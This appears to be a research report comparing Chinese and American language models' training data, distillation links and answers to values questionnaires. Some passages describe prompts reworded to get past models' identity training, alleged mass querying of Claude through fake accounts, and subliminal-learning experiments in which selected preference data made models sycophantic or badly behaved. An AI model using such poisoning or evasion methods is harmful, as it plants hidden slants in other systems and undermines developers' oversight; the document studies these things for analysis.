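The clearest published difference in training text is the amount of Chinese. DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V2 model describes 8.1 trillion tokens, with about 12 percent more Chinese than English. Llama 2's training text was almost 90 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese, according to Meta's 2023 report. For Llama 3, a year later, all languages other than English together made up about 8 percent.

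Other Chinese developers give less detail. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects but doesn't give each language's share. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5 describes 23 trillion tokens, with English and Chinese web pages as the main source of text, and says some of the material in other languages came from FineWeb-2, a public dataset from Hugging Face. None of these reports lists the websites or books the developer used. The American companies with closed models disclose even less, usually only broad categories such as public web pages and licensed material.

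DeepSeek's V2 report describes an unusual case of filtering pretraining text for values. The company removed what it called contentious content, including values influenced by regional cultures. The model then did worse than comparable models on the moral questions in MMLU, a widely used American multiple-choice test. DeepSeek attributed this to the filter and described those questions as mainly associated with American values. To check, three people independently answered 420 of the questions, and they often disagreed with one another and with the official answers.

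DeepSeek's filter shows that at least one Chinese developer tried to influence values during pretraining. It is weak evidence that the attempt worked, because the human disagreement suggests that the questions are a poor measure, and DeepSeek did not report training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text. The filter's stated aim was to avoid taking sides on culturally disputed topics, which is unexpected for a Chinese developer subject to a socialist values clause.

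### Who or what supplies the preference data

Reports from 2024 and 2025 show that Chinese developers used both people and models to judge responses. Alibaba trained a reward model for Qwen3 on human preference data and also used an older Qwen model to grade answers against reference solutions. For GLM-4.5, Zhipu combined human preference judgements with feedback from models.

DeepSeek relied heavily on its own models for preference feedback. For V3, it used Anthropic's constitutional approach, with the model's own votes on its answers as feedback. For R1, it built 66,000 preference pairs by asking V3 four times per pair which answer was better, with the answers in random order. It also trained a separate safety scorer on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe according to the company's guidelines. Yu notes that for earlier models, DeepSeek collected safety data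 on "various sensitive topics" and assigned twenty people to write test cases.

Kimi K2 also compared pairs of its own answers using written criteria such as clarity and objectivity. Moonshot first trained it to do this on in-house and public preference data. The public data may have introduced foreign values, because much public preference data records the choices of English speakers or American models, but Moonshot's report does not name the datasets.

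It is difficult to tell whose values the judgements express. The Chinese reports do not describe the human raters in detail or include their full instructions. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and reproduces parts of their instructions. But American companies now disclose little about who rates the answers of their leading models.

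When a model judges its own answers, any slant it already has can pass into the preference data, so self-judging does not remove the problem. Companies in both countries use model judges, which also makes their methods more alike, even when they share no data.

### The stage at which each difference acts

Differences in language mix affect the models during pretraining, as do China's limits on source text, though these limits are loose. Chinese rules probably have their strongest effect in post-training, because developers must make the model's direct output pass the tests. American model constitutions and specifications also apply at this stage. Keyword lists apply last, on the hosted service.

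The rules cover less than the phrase "core socialist values" suggests. The eight risks under that heading mostly concern the state, public order and obscenity. They include no position on divorce, euthanasia or what children owe their parents. The rules' list of kinds of discrimination doesn't name sexual orientation, though a final item covers "other types".

This makes it less surprising that Haslett and colleagues found American-looking moral answers in Chinese models. No Chinese rule stops a model from saying that divorce is justifiable. On such questions, the known differences in training are mainly a larger share of Chinese text, along with preference judges whom nobody outside the companies can identify. The differences are much larger on China-sensitive questions, because Chinese developers have to train and test for them.

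## Shared web text, copied outputs and common training methods

Chinese and American developers download many of the same web pages, train on text that other companies' models wrote, and follow methods that rivals have published. This makes their models less independent of one another. Developers in each country borrow from the other, and some American models now depend on Chinese ones for training data and judging answers.

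### Web text

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. Both American and Chinese developers have used them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on Common Crawl text, and DeepSeek's report on its first language model describes removing duplicates across 91 Common Crawl snapshots. By Common Crawl's counts, a little over 40 percent of the pages are in English and about 5 percent in Chinese. Developers can also download collections that others have already filtered, as Zhipu did with FineWeb-2.

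Training on the same text leaves measurable similarities between models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 250 fixed knowledge prompts to 32 open models and recorded which tokens each model's late internal layers pointed to. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of tokens the two had in common by the number that appeared for either. Models that different teams had trained separately on identical text scored 0.48, compared with 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. After a correction for vocabulary, the first two groups score almost the same (0.35 and 0.33), while unrelated models score 0.17.

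Models trained on identical text became similar within the first 1 percent of training, before they could do the tasks well. Growing capability therefore cannot be the only cause of the similarity, which counts in favour of shared text over convergent formation as the explanation. However, the prompts tested knowledge rather than values.

### The distillation allegations

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million conversations with Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to the link index *‘DeepSeek’ directory*. OpenAI made its accusation against DeepSeek in a memo that Reuters reported in February. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*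 (2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson also described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard. This second argument defends distillation without denying that Chinese companies use it.

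The American companies base their accusations on account records that outsiders cannot check, and they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Evidence from Chinese sources is more persuasive. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. Because the documents come from many kinds of organisation, they are better evidence that the practice is widespread in China than of what any one leading laboratory did.

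Reuters notes that distillation could also undercut American restrictions on chip sales to China, because Chinese developers can build on their American rivals' capabilities. But distillation does not necessarily transfer values and capabilities together. A model trained on another model's answers could pick up its opinions while gaining little skill, or gain a lot of skill and no opinions if all the answers were computer code.

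Sixteen million conversations is very little text for pretraining. At 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what DeepSeek used for V4. But sixteen million conversations is a lot for post-training. DeepSeek reports using 1.5 million example answers for the stage in which V3 learned by imitation. Copied answers could therefore have a large effect at the stage that does most to shape how a model responds to moral questions.

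### Models that give the wrong name

Some models introduce themselves as ChatGPT or Claude when they are neither. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by starting with 50 prompts and using a program to reword them repeatedly to get past each model's training about its own identity. Another model judged the answers. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao, a Chinese model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, gave almost none. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, while Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT.

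DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as another known model in 25 percent of attempts. The rate falls to 7 percent when the prompt must contain no words about identity, which means many of the prompts may have suggested the wrong name.

Base models made this mistake much more often than post-trained ones. Qwen 2.5 7B made it in 21 percent of attempts as a base model and 0.1 percent after post-training. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more heavily distilled, but a simpler explanation is ordinary web text, which has included many chatbot conversations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate of any base model tested, 29 percent, although Meta has not been a main suspect in this dispute. The drop after post-training also shows that developers can easily teach a model its own name, so a model giving the correct name is weak evidence of independence.

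Models from outside China make the same mistake. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer when questioned. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, and some named more than one. Those naming DeepSeek included models from the American companies Arcee and Prime Intellect, and a model from France's Mistral named Anthropic. In *STEMMA* (2026), too, the models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

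### Detecting a teacher from a model's answers

Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and detail.

| Model | Developer's country | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, earlier version | United States | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max | China | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 4.10 |
| GLM-4-Plus | China | 4.05 |
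| Phi-4 | United States | 4.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | United States | 3.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | 3.74 |
| Doubao-Pro | China | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | United States | 3.63 |

Three of the Chinese models resembled GPT-4o more than Google's, Anthropic's and Meta's models did. GLM-4-Plus scored the same as Phi-4, which Microsoft openly trained on other models' output. Similar answers do not prove copying, however, since two companies could arrive at the same style by hiring similar raters.

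A more direct method looks for changes between two versions of a model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take an answer $y$ from a possible teacher and calculate

$$f(y) = \ell_{\text{earlier}}(y) - \ell_{\text{later}}(y)$$

where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token, a measure of how surprising a model finds the text. A positive score means that the later version finds the teacher's answer more predictable than its predecessor did. The candidate with the highest scores is the likeliest teacher.

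In tests on 19 models that the researchers had distilled themselves, this method picked the right teacher out of four almost every time, and in one series of tests it needed only 32 training examples. It also identified the teachers of seven public models whose origins were known. It was much harder to tell whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher at all. Accuracy was 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, on a kind of teacher that was not used to set the threshold.

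The results for disputed models are therefore only leads, and Rawat and colleagues call them preliminary. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Two other reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, ranked near the top among its possible teachers. Like o1, R1 also tended to use unusual characters outside the basic English set. But this signal was more than ten times as strong in R1 as in models known to have learned from o1, so something else probably contributed, perhaps the large difference between R1 and the much older DeepSeek model used for comparison. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which is a party to the dispute.

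The same method pointed to DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of Alibaba's later QwQ-32B, so Chinese models may not be independent of each other either. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open models, it ranked R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers. That result is especially doubtful because the only older OpenAI model it could compare was GPT-2 XL, from 2019. The method also works poorly when a teacher's written reasoning is hidden, as o1's is, so it can miss real cases of copying.

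### Chinese models in American training

Training methods spread through publication. DeepSeek adopted Anthropic's constitutional approach, and American projects such as Olmo have adopted a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek published in 2024. The method grades each answer against the average of several answers to the same question. Developers can use it to train a model toward almost any values, and the data and judges they use with it are more likely to favor particular values than the method itself.

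Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built an AI system to trace these dependencies through technical reports, code and dataset pages. They studied four well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and the research assistant DR Tulu from Ai2, Nemotron 3 Super from the chip maker Nvidia, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. They verified 1,654 links, and for each release at least three quarters led to another organisation. Only 28 links were to models whose weights the developers had reused, while another 350 were to models or datasets used to generate, filter or alter training data.

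Chinese models do much of this generating, filtering and judging of data. In the full set of links, the models used most often were Qwen2.5-32B (70 uses), DeepSeek-R1 (43), Llama 3.3 70B (36), Qwen3-32B (33) and GPT-4.1 (32). Qwen3-32B graded Olmo 3's answers to prompts without checkable solutions. Nvidia built the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super on a large Qwen3 model and trained it partly on public votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep value biases from the language models they start from, which suggests that Qwen's preferences could reach Nemotron through its reward model.

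Licences may encourage the trend towards training on Chinese models' output. Meta's Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's output to improve other companies' language models. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Ai2 had remade existing maths and code datasets with Qwen in place of Llama, and had filtered another to keep only samples from DeepSeek and Qwen.

The tracing relies on what developers disclose, so it gives a minimum for these four releases. It reveals very little about GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers publish far less and can use their own strong models as teachers and judges.

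Some American products are built on Chinese weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2, which started from Kimi. The research model s1.1-32B, from a mostly American team, started from Qwen and was trained on reasoning written by R1. Counting such models as American in a survey would mean comparing Chinese models with models built on Chinese weights.

### Agreement in answers and mistakes

Several studies have measured how similar models are without investigating whether one copied another. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers from a single model were not much more similar to each other, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. OpenAI's models and Alibaba's hosted Qwen models tended to resemble models from other families too.

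When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated one of the requests, for a metaphor about time, with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 percent of the answers compared time to a river. The figure was 90.2 percent in the original study's data from 43 open models. Neither study asked people for metaphors, so nobody knows how much more often models make this comparison than people do.

Models can agree on the usual answer and still have distinct habits. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a survey that asked 105 models 96 questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a color", and found that their answers were very similar. Yet 40 answers were enough to identify which of 94 models had given them with 92.5 percent accuracy, because each model repeatedly departs from the consensus in its own way.

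Mistakes are better evidence of common origins than correct answers, which models can reach independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option:

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
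| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The measure can reveal undisclosed relationships between models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9 percent of the time, though neither company is known to have announced a connection. Models from the same developer agreed somewhat more than others, but on HELM accuracy mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with 5.5 points more agreement, while having the same developer went with 2.2 points more.

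This pattern need not mean that capable models are converging, because a more accurate picture of the world should not lead two models to the same false answer. Shared text that repeats the same mistakes would produce such agreement, as would questions with a tempting wrong option. So would errors in the official answer key, since two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues compared companies rather than countries, so their regression does not show whether Chinese and American models agree on mistakes less often than two American models do.

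### What a student picks up from its teacher

Distillation can pass on traits that the training text does not appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They removed any reference to the animal and trained a student model on the numbers. The student often came to prefer the same animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a Qwen model when the teacher and student were the same kind of model.

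Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. In a simplified version of the argument, both start from the same weights, and the teacher's training then shifts its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. This changes its outputs by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that learns to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's will first move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the learning step. Multiplying the two movements together gives

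$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student does not move against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. This guarantee does not hold for a student that starts from different weights, because its $J$ is different. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights.

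Later experiments have softened this conclusion. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between small models that differed in starting weights, training text or design, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were identical models, 97 percent of students came to favour the animal more than every control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When one came from the Pythia family and the other from OLMo, 14 percent did, typically by 2.5 points. Part of the signal was how often the teacher wrote each number, which any student can learn.

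*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in larger models. A Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), skill at counting letters passed from one copy of a Qwen model to another through training on unrelated answers, but an Nvidia student showed no measurable gain.

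Hidden traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with Tulu 2.5, a public collection of preference data. The researchers gave a teacher model a biased instruction and kept the answer pairs where the instruction strengthened the teacher's preference for the answer already marked as better. Training on these pairs made five models, including a Llama and a Qwen, more sycophantic or otherwise badly behaved, depending on the instruction. An ordinary preference dataset may also have a slant, but probably a weaker one, since the researchers selected these pairs deliberately.

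A Chinese company that distils Claude normally trains a model that has different starting weights from Claude's, so hidden preferences should mostly not transfer. Openly expressed values can transfer through imitation of the text. If Claude answers that divorce is a private matter and that hitting children is wrong, a model trained on those answers learns to give the same answers. How many of these values Chinese models absorbed depends on the share of copied answers that contained moral advice, which no public source gives. Hidden preferences matter more for products built directly on another company's weights, such as Composer 2.

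### Which pairs are closest to independent

Shared text is the most certain of the four channels and affects every pair of leading models. Chinese developers have very likely distilled American models into their own, but the effect on values is unmeasured. Published methods probably matter least unless data or a judging model comes with them. Transfer from Chinese models to American ones is well documented for open American models but almost undocumented for the closed ones that most people use.

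The leaks have also accumulated over time:

| Period | New source of leakage | Pairs closest to independent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2022 | Web text and published methods | Base models trained mainly in different languages, such as GPT-3 and Huawei's PanGu-α |
| 2023 to 2024 | Chatbot text online; answers copied from GPT | Doubao with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 |
| 2025 | R1's openly published reasoning | No pair with good evidence; those without OpenAI or DeepSeek are the likeliest |
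| 2026 | Large-scale querying of Claude, as alleged; more Chinese judges and weights in American models | None known |

The choice of Doubao is based on one study of models from 2024, and low similarity to GPT-4o does not rule out other borrowing. Doubao is also missing from the moral survey study by Haslett and colleagues. Their ten Chinese models include DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B, which all scored above 4 for similarity to GPT-4o, and three of their ten American models are versions of GPT. In that study, comparisons with Claude or Llama are therefore somewhat safer than comparisons with GPT.

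GPT-3 and PanGu-α would make the cleanest comparison, because both predate ChatGPT and so could not have been trained on its answers. But they are far weaker than current models, so comparing them would be a poor test of whether models form similar values independently.

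## Answers to human values questionnaires

Social scientists measure people's values with questionnaires that ask them to rate statements or actions. Researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models and compared the models' ratings with those of people in China and the United States. The most thorough comparison found very little difference between Chinese and American models. Some smaller studies found that Chinese models answer more like people in China, but several of those results depend on how the researchers chose, worded or scored the questions.

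### Twenty models and two surveys

Haslett and colleagues gave their ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". Respondents rate how well each one describes them, from 1 to 5. Six statements cover each of six themes: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The other questionnaire consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Respondents rate how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

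The researchers used existing human answers from 517 Chinese people and 515 Americans to the moral questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese people and 2,357 Americans to the World Values Survey. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, with a prompt that described it as Chinese, American or neither. The model answered every question 20 times in each of these six conditions, and the researchers averaged the answers.

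In the main analysis, the prompt did not mention nationality. The researchers compared Chinese people's answers with the models' answers in Chinese, and Americans' answers with the models' answers in English, which should have made any Chinese pattern easier to detect.

Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Ernie 4.5 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite each refused to answer at least one World Values Survey question, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts. The main analysis of that survey excludes them, leaving eight Chinese models and seven American ones. More models answered when the prompt gave them a nationality, and in a check on 17 models, the same questions accounted for the result. Still, the excluded models might have differed most on the questions they refused to answer.

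### How the similarity score works

Haslett and colleagues treated each set of ratings as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between a model's list $a$ and a person's list $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Before doing this, they standardised each list by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. In this example with invented ratings, the number in brackets is the rating minus that respondent's average.

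| Action | Model | American | Chinese respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8 (+2) | 7 (+1) | 4 (0) |
| Homosexuality | 9 (+3) | 8 (+2) | 2 (−2) |
| Death penalty | 4 (−2) | 6 (0) | 7 (+3) |
| Parents hitting children | 3 (−3) | 3 (−3) | 3 (−1) |

Multiplying the model's bracketed numbers by the American's, row by row, and adding the products gives 2 + 6 + 0 + 9 = 17. The squares add up to 26 for the model and 14 for the American, so the similarity is 17/√(26 × 14), or 0.89. For the model and the Chinese respondent, the products add up to −9 and the similarity is −0.47. The model's answers largely agree with the American's about which actions are more justifiable than others, and tend to disagree with the Chinese respondent's.

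Without subtracting the averages, the two scores would be 0.98 and 0.76. All the original ratings are positive, so any two lists look fairly similar. (Dividing by the standard deviation does not change the cosine.) The disadvantage of subtracting is that the score does not reflect how strict a respondent is overall. If the American had rated every action two points lower, the similarity would still be 0.89.

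### The questions that produce the American pattern

On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese people was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, a large gap given that the average similarity across all conditions was 0.43. The gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the moral questionnaire the gap was about 0.175, with no detectable difference between the two groups of models.

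Haslett and colleagues removed questions in turn and recalculated the similarities to find out which ones mattered. Removing the six care statements shrank the gap on the moral questionnaire by 0.056, about a third. Removing the statements on loyalty or authority widened it. The care result is consistent with the idea that developers in both countries train models to avoid harm, but does not rule out the other explanations.

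No question on the World Values Survey mattered as much. The whole gap in this analysis was 0.278, and removing the question on homosexuality reduced it the most, by 0.028, or about a tenth. The next largest reductions came from removing the questions on corporal punishment (0.025), casual sex (0.019), and claiming government benefits to which one is not entitled (0.018). The similarity to Americans is therefore spread over many questions. Chinese participants found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and the other two more justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models reflected the values of the developer's country.

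### Why "American" may be the wrong label

On the moral questionnaire, even the Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly closer to the ratings of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. This could happen if Chinese participants differed more among themselves than Americans did. Almost any averaged list would then match a typical American better than a typical Chinese person, and a model's ratings are themselves averages of 20 answers.

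Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that the gap was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average. So the models do tend towards American answers, but the raw gap probably overstates how much. The World Values Survey is better evidence because the Chinese average on it was closer to Chinese individuals, as it should be.

The study compared the models with only two countries. But *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) covered 11 countries and languages, and tested ten models from the United States, France and China on 63 questions from two international surveys. Across 332,640 responses, the models showed very similar patterns wherever they came from. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some issues, such as social tolerance. Their answers were biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States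 and Japan.

In the human data, the same four countries resembled one another, while China did not closely resemble any of the other ten. A model that gives answers typical of rich democracies will look American if it is compared only with the United States and China. It is therefore safest to conclude from the finding by Haslett and colleagues only that Chinese models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people.

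### The Economist's map of 25 models

In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey and placed the models on a well-known map of the world's countries (Why Evolution Is True, *More biases of AI models*, 2026). One axis runs from traditional, mostly religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal freedom. Most models were in the secular, self-expressive part of the map, generally further out than the countries there. Grok was the main exception. Its answers favoured personal freedom but were more traditional than those of nearly all countries.

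Some models were far apart, and their positions did not follow nationality. In *AI Worldviews*, the investor Tunguz (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 nearly coincided. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was next to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash. But DeepSeek R1 and the company's later V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional-to-secular axis. Tunguz attributes the close matches to shared training data and similar human raters, and the gap between the two DeepSeek models to different post-training choices.

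Copying could also explain the match between GPT-4o and R1, since other tests have found that DeepSeek's models of that period resembled OpenAI's. But the match could be chance, because 25 models form 300 pairs and a few are likely to be very close on a two-dimensional map. The distance between the two DeepSeek models is more informative, because if one company's models can differ that much between versions, the company's nationality does not determine the result. That distance is also evidence against a simple version of convergent formation, in which each more capable model gets closer to a common set of values.

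However, only ten questions determine a country's position on the map's two axes, according to *ai values*, a GitHub project on the values models have learned. They include questions about the importance of God, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. The questions on national pride and abortion produced the fewest usable answers in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. A model that reports no national pride because it is a computer program could therefore appear more secular for reasons unrelated to religion.

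The Economist also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie's answers rated God as extremely important, expressed great pride in British citizenship and supported law and order more strongly than those of any leading model. This is good evidence that training text can shape answers to such questions, but weaker evidence about whether highly capable models come to form similar values.

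### Studies that find a Chinese pattern

The 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which found collectivist values in two Chinese models, is now mainly of historical interest. Haslett and colleagues point out that it used its 30 Chinese students to represent Westerners, on the assumption that young, educated people hold more individualist values. Later models from the same two companies, GLM-4-Plus and Ernie 4.5, answered the moral questionnaire more like Americans. The models may have changed as chatbot text spread online and developers copied one another's outputs, or the two tests may measure different things.

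In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek R1 a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It describes 40 people, such as someone who likes being in charge and telling others what to do, and respondents rate how similar they are to each one. All three models gave high ratings to people who value helping others, justice and nature. DeepSeek gave markedly lower ratings than the other two to people who seek power or achievement, which Segerer links to Chinese collectivism.

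The estimate is very uncertain. The extra reduction for DeepSeek was 2.08 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), which cuts the odds of a higher rating to about an eighth. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.096, which is hardly any effect, to 5.28, which would cut the odds to about 1/200. Contrary to Segerer's prediction, DeepSeek did not rate helping others higher than the American models did. Segerer describes DeepSeek as trained mainly on Chinese text, although the company reported only slightly more Chinese than English for V2.

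DeepSeek's explanations suggest that its low ratings may come from how it describes itself rather than from Chinese culture. It often wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also wrote that it had no personal desire to impress anyone, but it chose "a little like me" on the grounds that its developers judge its performance.

Other studies use the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures on six dimensions. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave his 24-question survey to two DeepSeek models and four GPT models. Each dimension combines the average answers to four questions. Power distance, for example, which is how far people accept unequal power, is

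$$35(m_{07} - m_{02}) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C$$

where $m_{07}$ is the average answer to question 7 and $C$ is a constant that shifts the scores towards a scale from 0 to 100. Luther and Brown then added up the distances between a model's six scores and a country's. When they asked in English without mentioning a country, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States and V3.1 was 76.25, about the same as GPT-5's 76.75. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations of language and assigned nationality. GPT-4, by contrast, was closer to China (127.75) than to the United States (191.75) when asked in English.

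These distances depend heavily on $C$. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that one cannot tell from the published country scores which constant they include, and concludes that a model's absolute scores are not comparable with them. A different constant would raise or lower all the models' scores together, and might bring DeepSeek closer to China. It would not change the differences between models on any dimension, so comparisons between models are safer than comparisons with countries.

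### Choosing questions on which the models differ

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim of a national difference, concluding that models reflect the values of the country where they are developed. Negru and colleagues collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed. Each statement had a score from −2 to +2 on each relevant Hofstede dimension.

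For their main comparison, however, they kept only the statements on which the two groups had answered differently. This guaranteed a difference between the groups, though not its direction, which matched the difference between Chinese and American people on all six dimensions. But the American models answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese, so the language could have caused part of the difference.

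One of these statements was that everyone has a right to choose when and how they die. The American models agreed and the Chinese models disagreed. A consistent split over assisted dying would count against convergent formation, but this is only one statement, and the researchers selected it because the groups disagreed about it.

The results for all the statements look very different. These are the average scores when all four models answered in English:

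| Dimension (what a higher score means) | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (accepts unequal power) | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Achievement (competition, distinct gender roles) | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.65 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance (dislikes risk) | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.74 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
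| Indulgence (enjoyment over restraint) | −0.34 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.61 |

The closest pairs each contain one American and one Chinese model. The differences on the six dimensions add up to 0.75 between Llama and DeepSeek and 0.81 between GPT and Qwen, compared with 2.88 between the two American models and 3.08 between the two Chinese ones. The same pairs are closest when the Chinese models answer in Chinese. Negru and colleagues note that Qwen fits the Chinese profile well but DeepSeek does not. They suggest that the two models may reflect different sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers may have had an international audience in mind.

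These scores have their own limitations. The same four models decided which dimensions each statement was relevant to and how to score it, though human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed about 95 percent of the relevance judgements. The scores for long-term orientation depend on only 24 statements. The researchers also used Google Translate for the Chinese versions and had no Chinese speaker check them. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that models' values divide by country. It isn't evidence that all models have the same values either, because the differences within each country are large.

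A values study of chatbots from February 2025 found another grouping that crosses borders. In the Smith School of Business's *The culture clash with AI bots*, a researcher recalls that France's Mistral, America's Claude and China's DeepSeek particularly emphasized following rules, while others put more weight on independent thought and action.

### Whose answers the models give

The studies disagree partly because a questionnaire written for people doesn't specify whose answers a model should give. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that, without further instructions, models switched between answering as a person and as a machine. Asked how important leisure time was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI needs no leisure. Averaging such answers produces a score in the middle that doesn't represent either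 way of answering.

The researchers dealt with this by telling the models to answer from the perspective of a human, and left the other answers out of most of their analysis. Luther and Brown changed the questions to ask what the average person feels. A model could answer this accurately by describing people in the country it has read most about, even if its own answers would be different. Haslett and colleagues kept the original "you" and required the models to answer with only a number. Segerer let the models explain their answers, and so learned DeepSeek's reason for its low ratings.

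The role a model adopts could make models' answers more similar as well as more different. If developers in both countries train their assistants to be modest and helpful, the assistants will probably rate helping others high and power low when they describe themselves. Their elicited values really would agree, but they might not agree on other kinds of questions.

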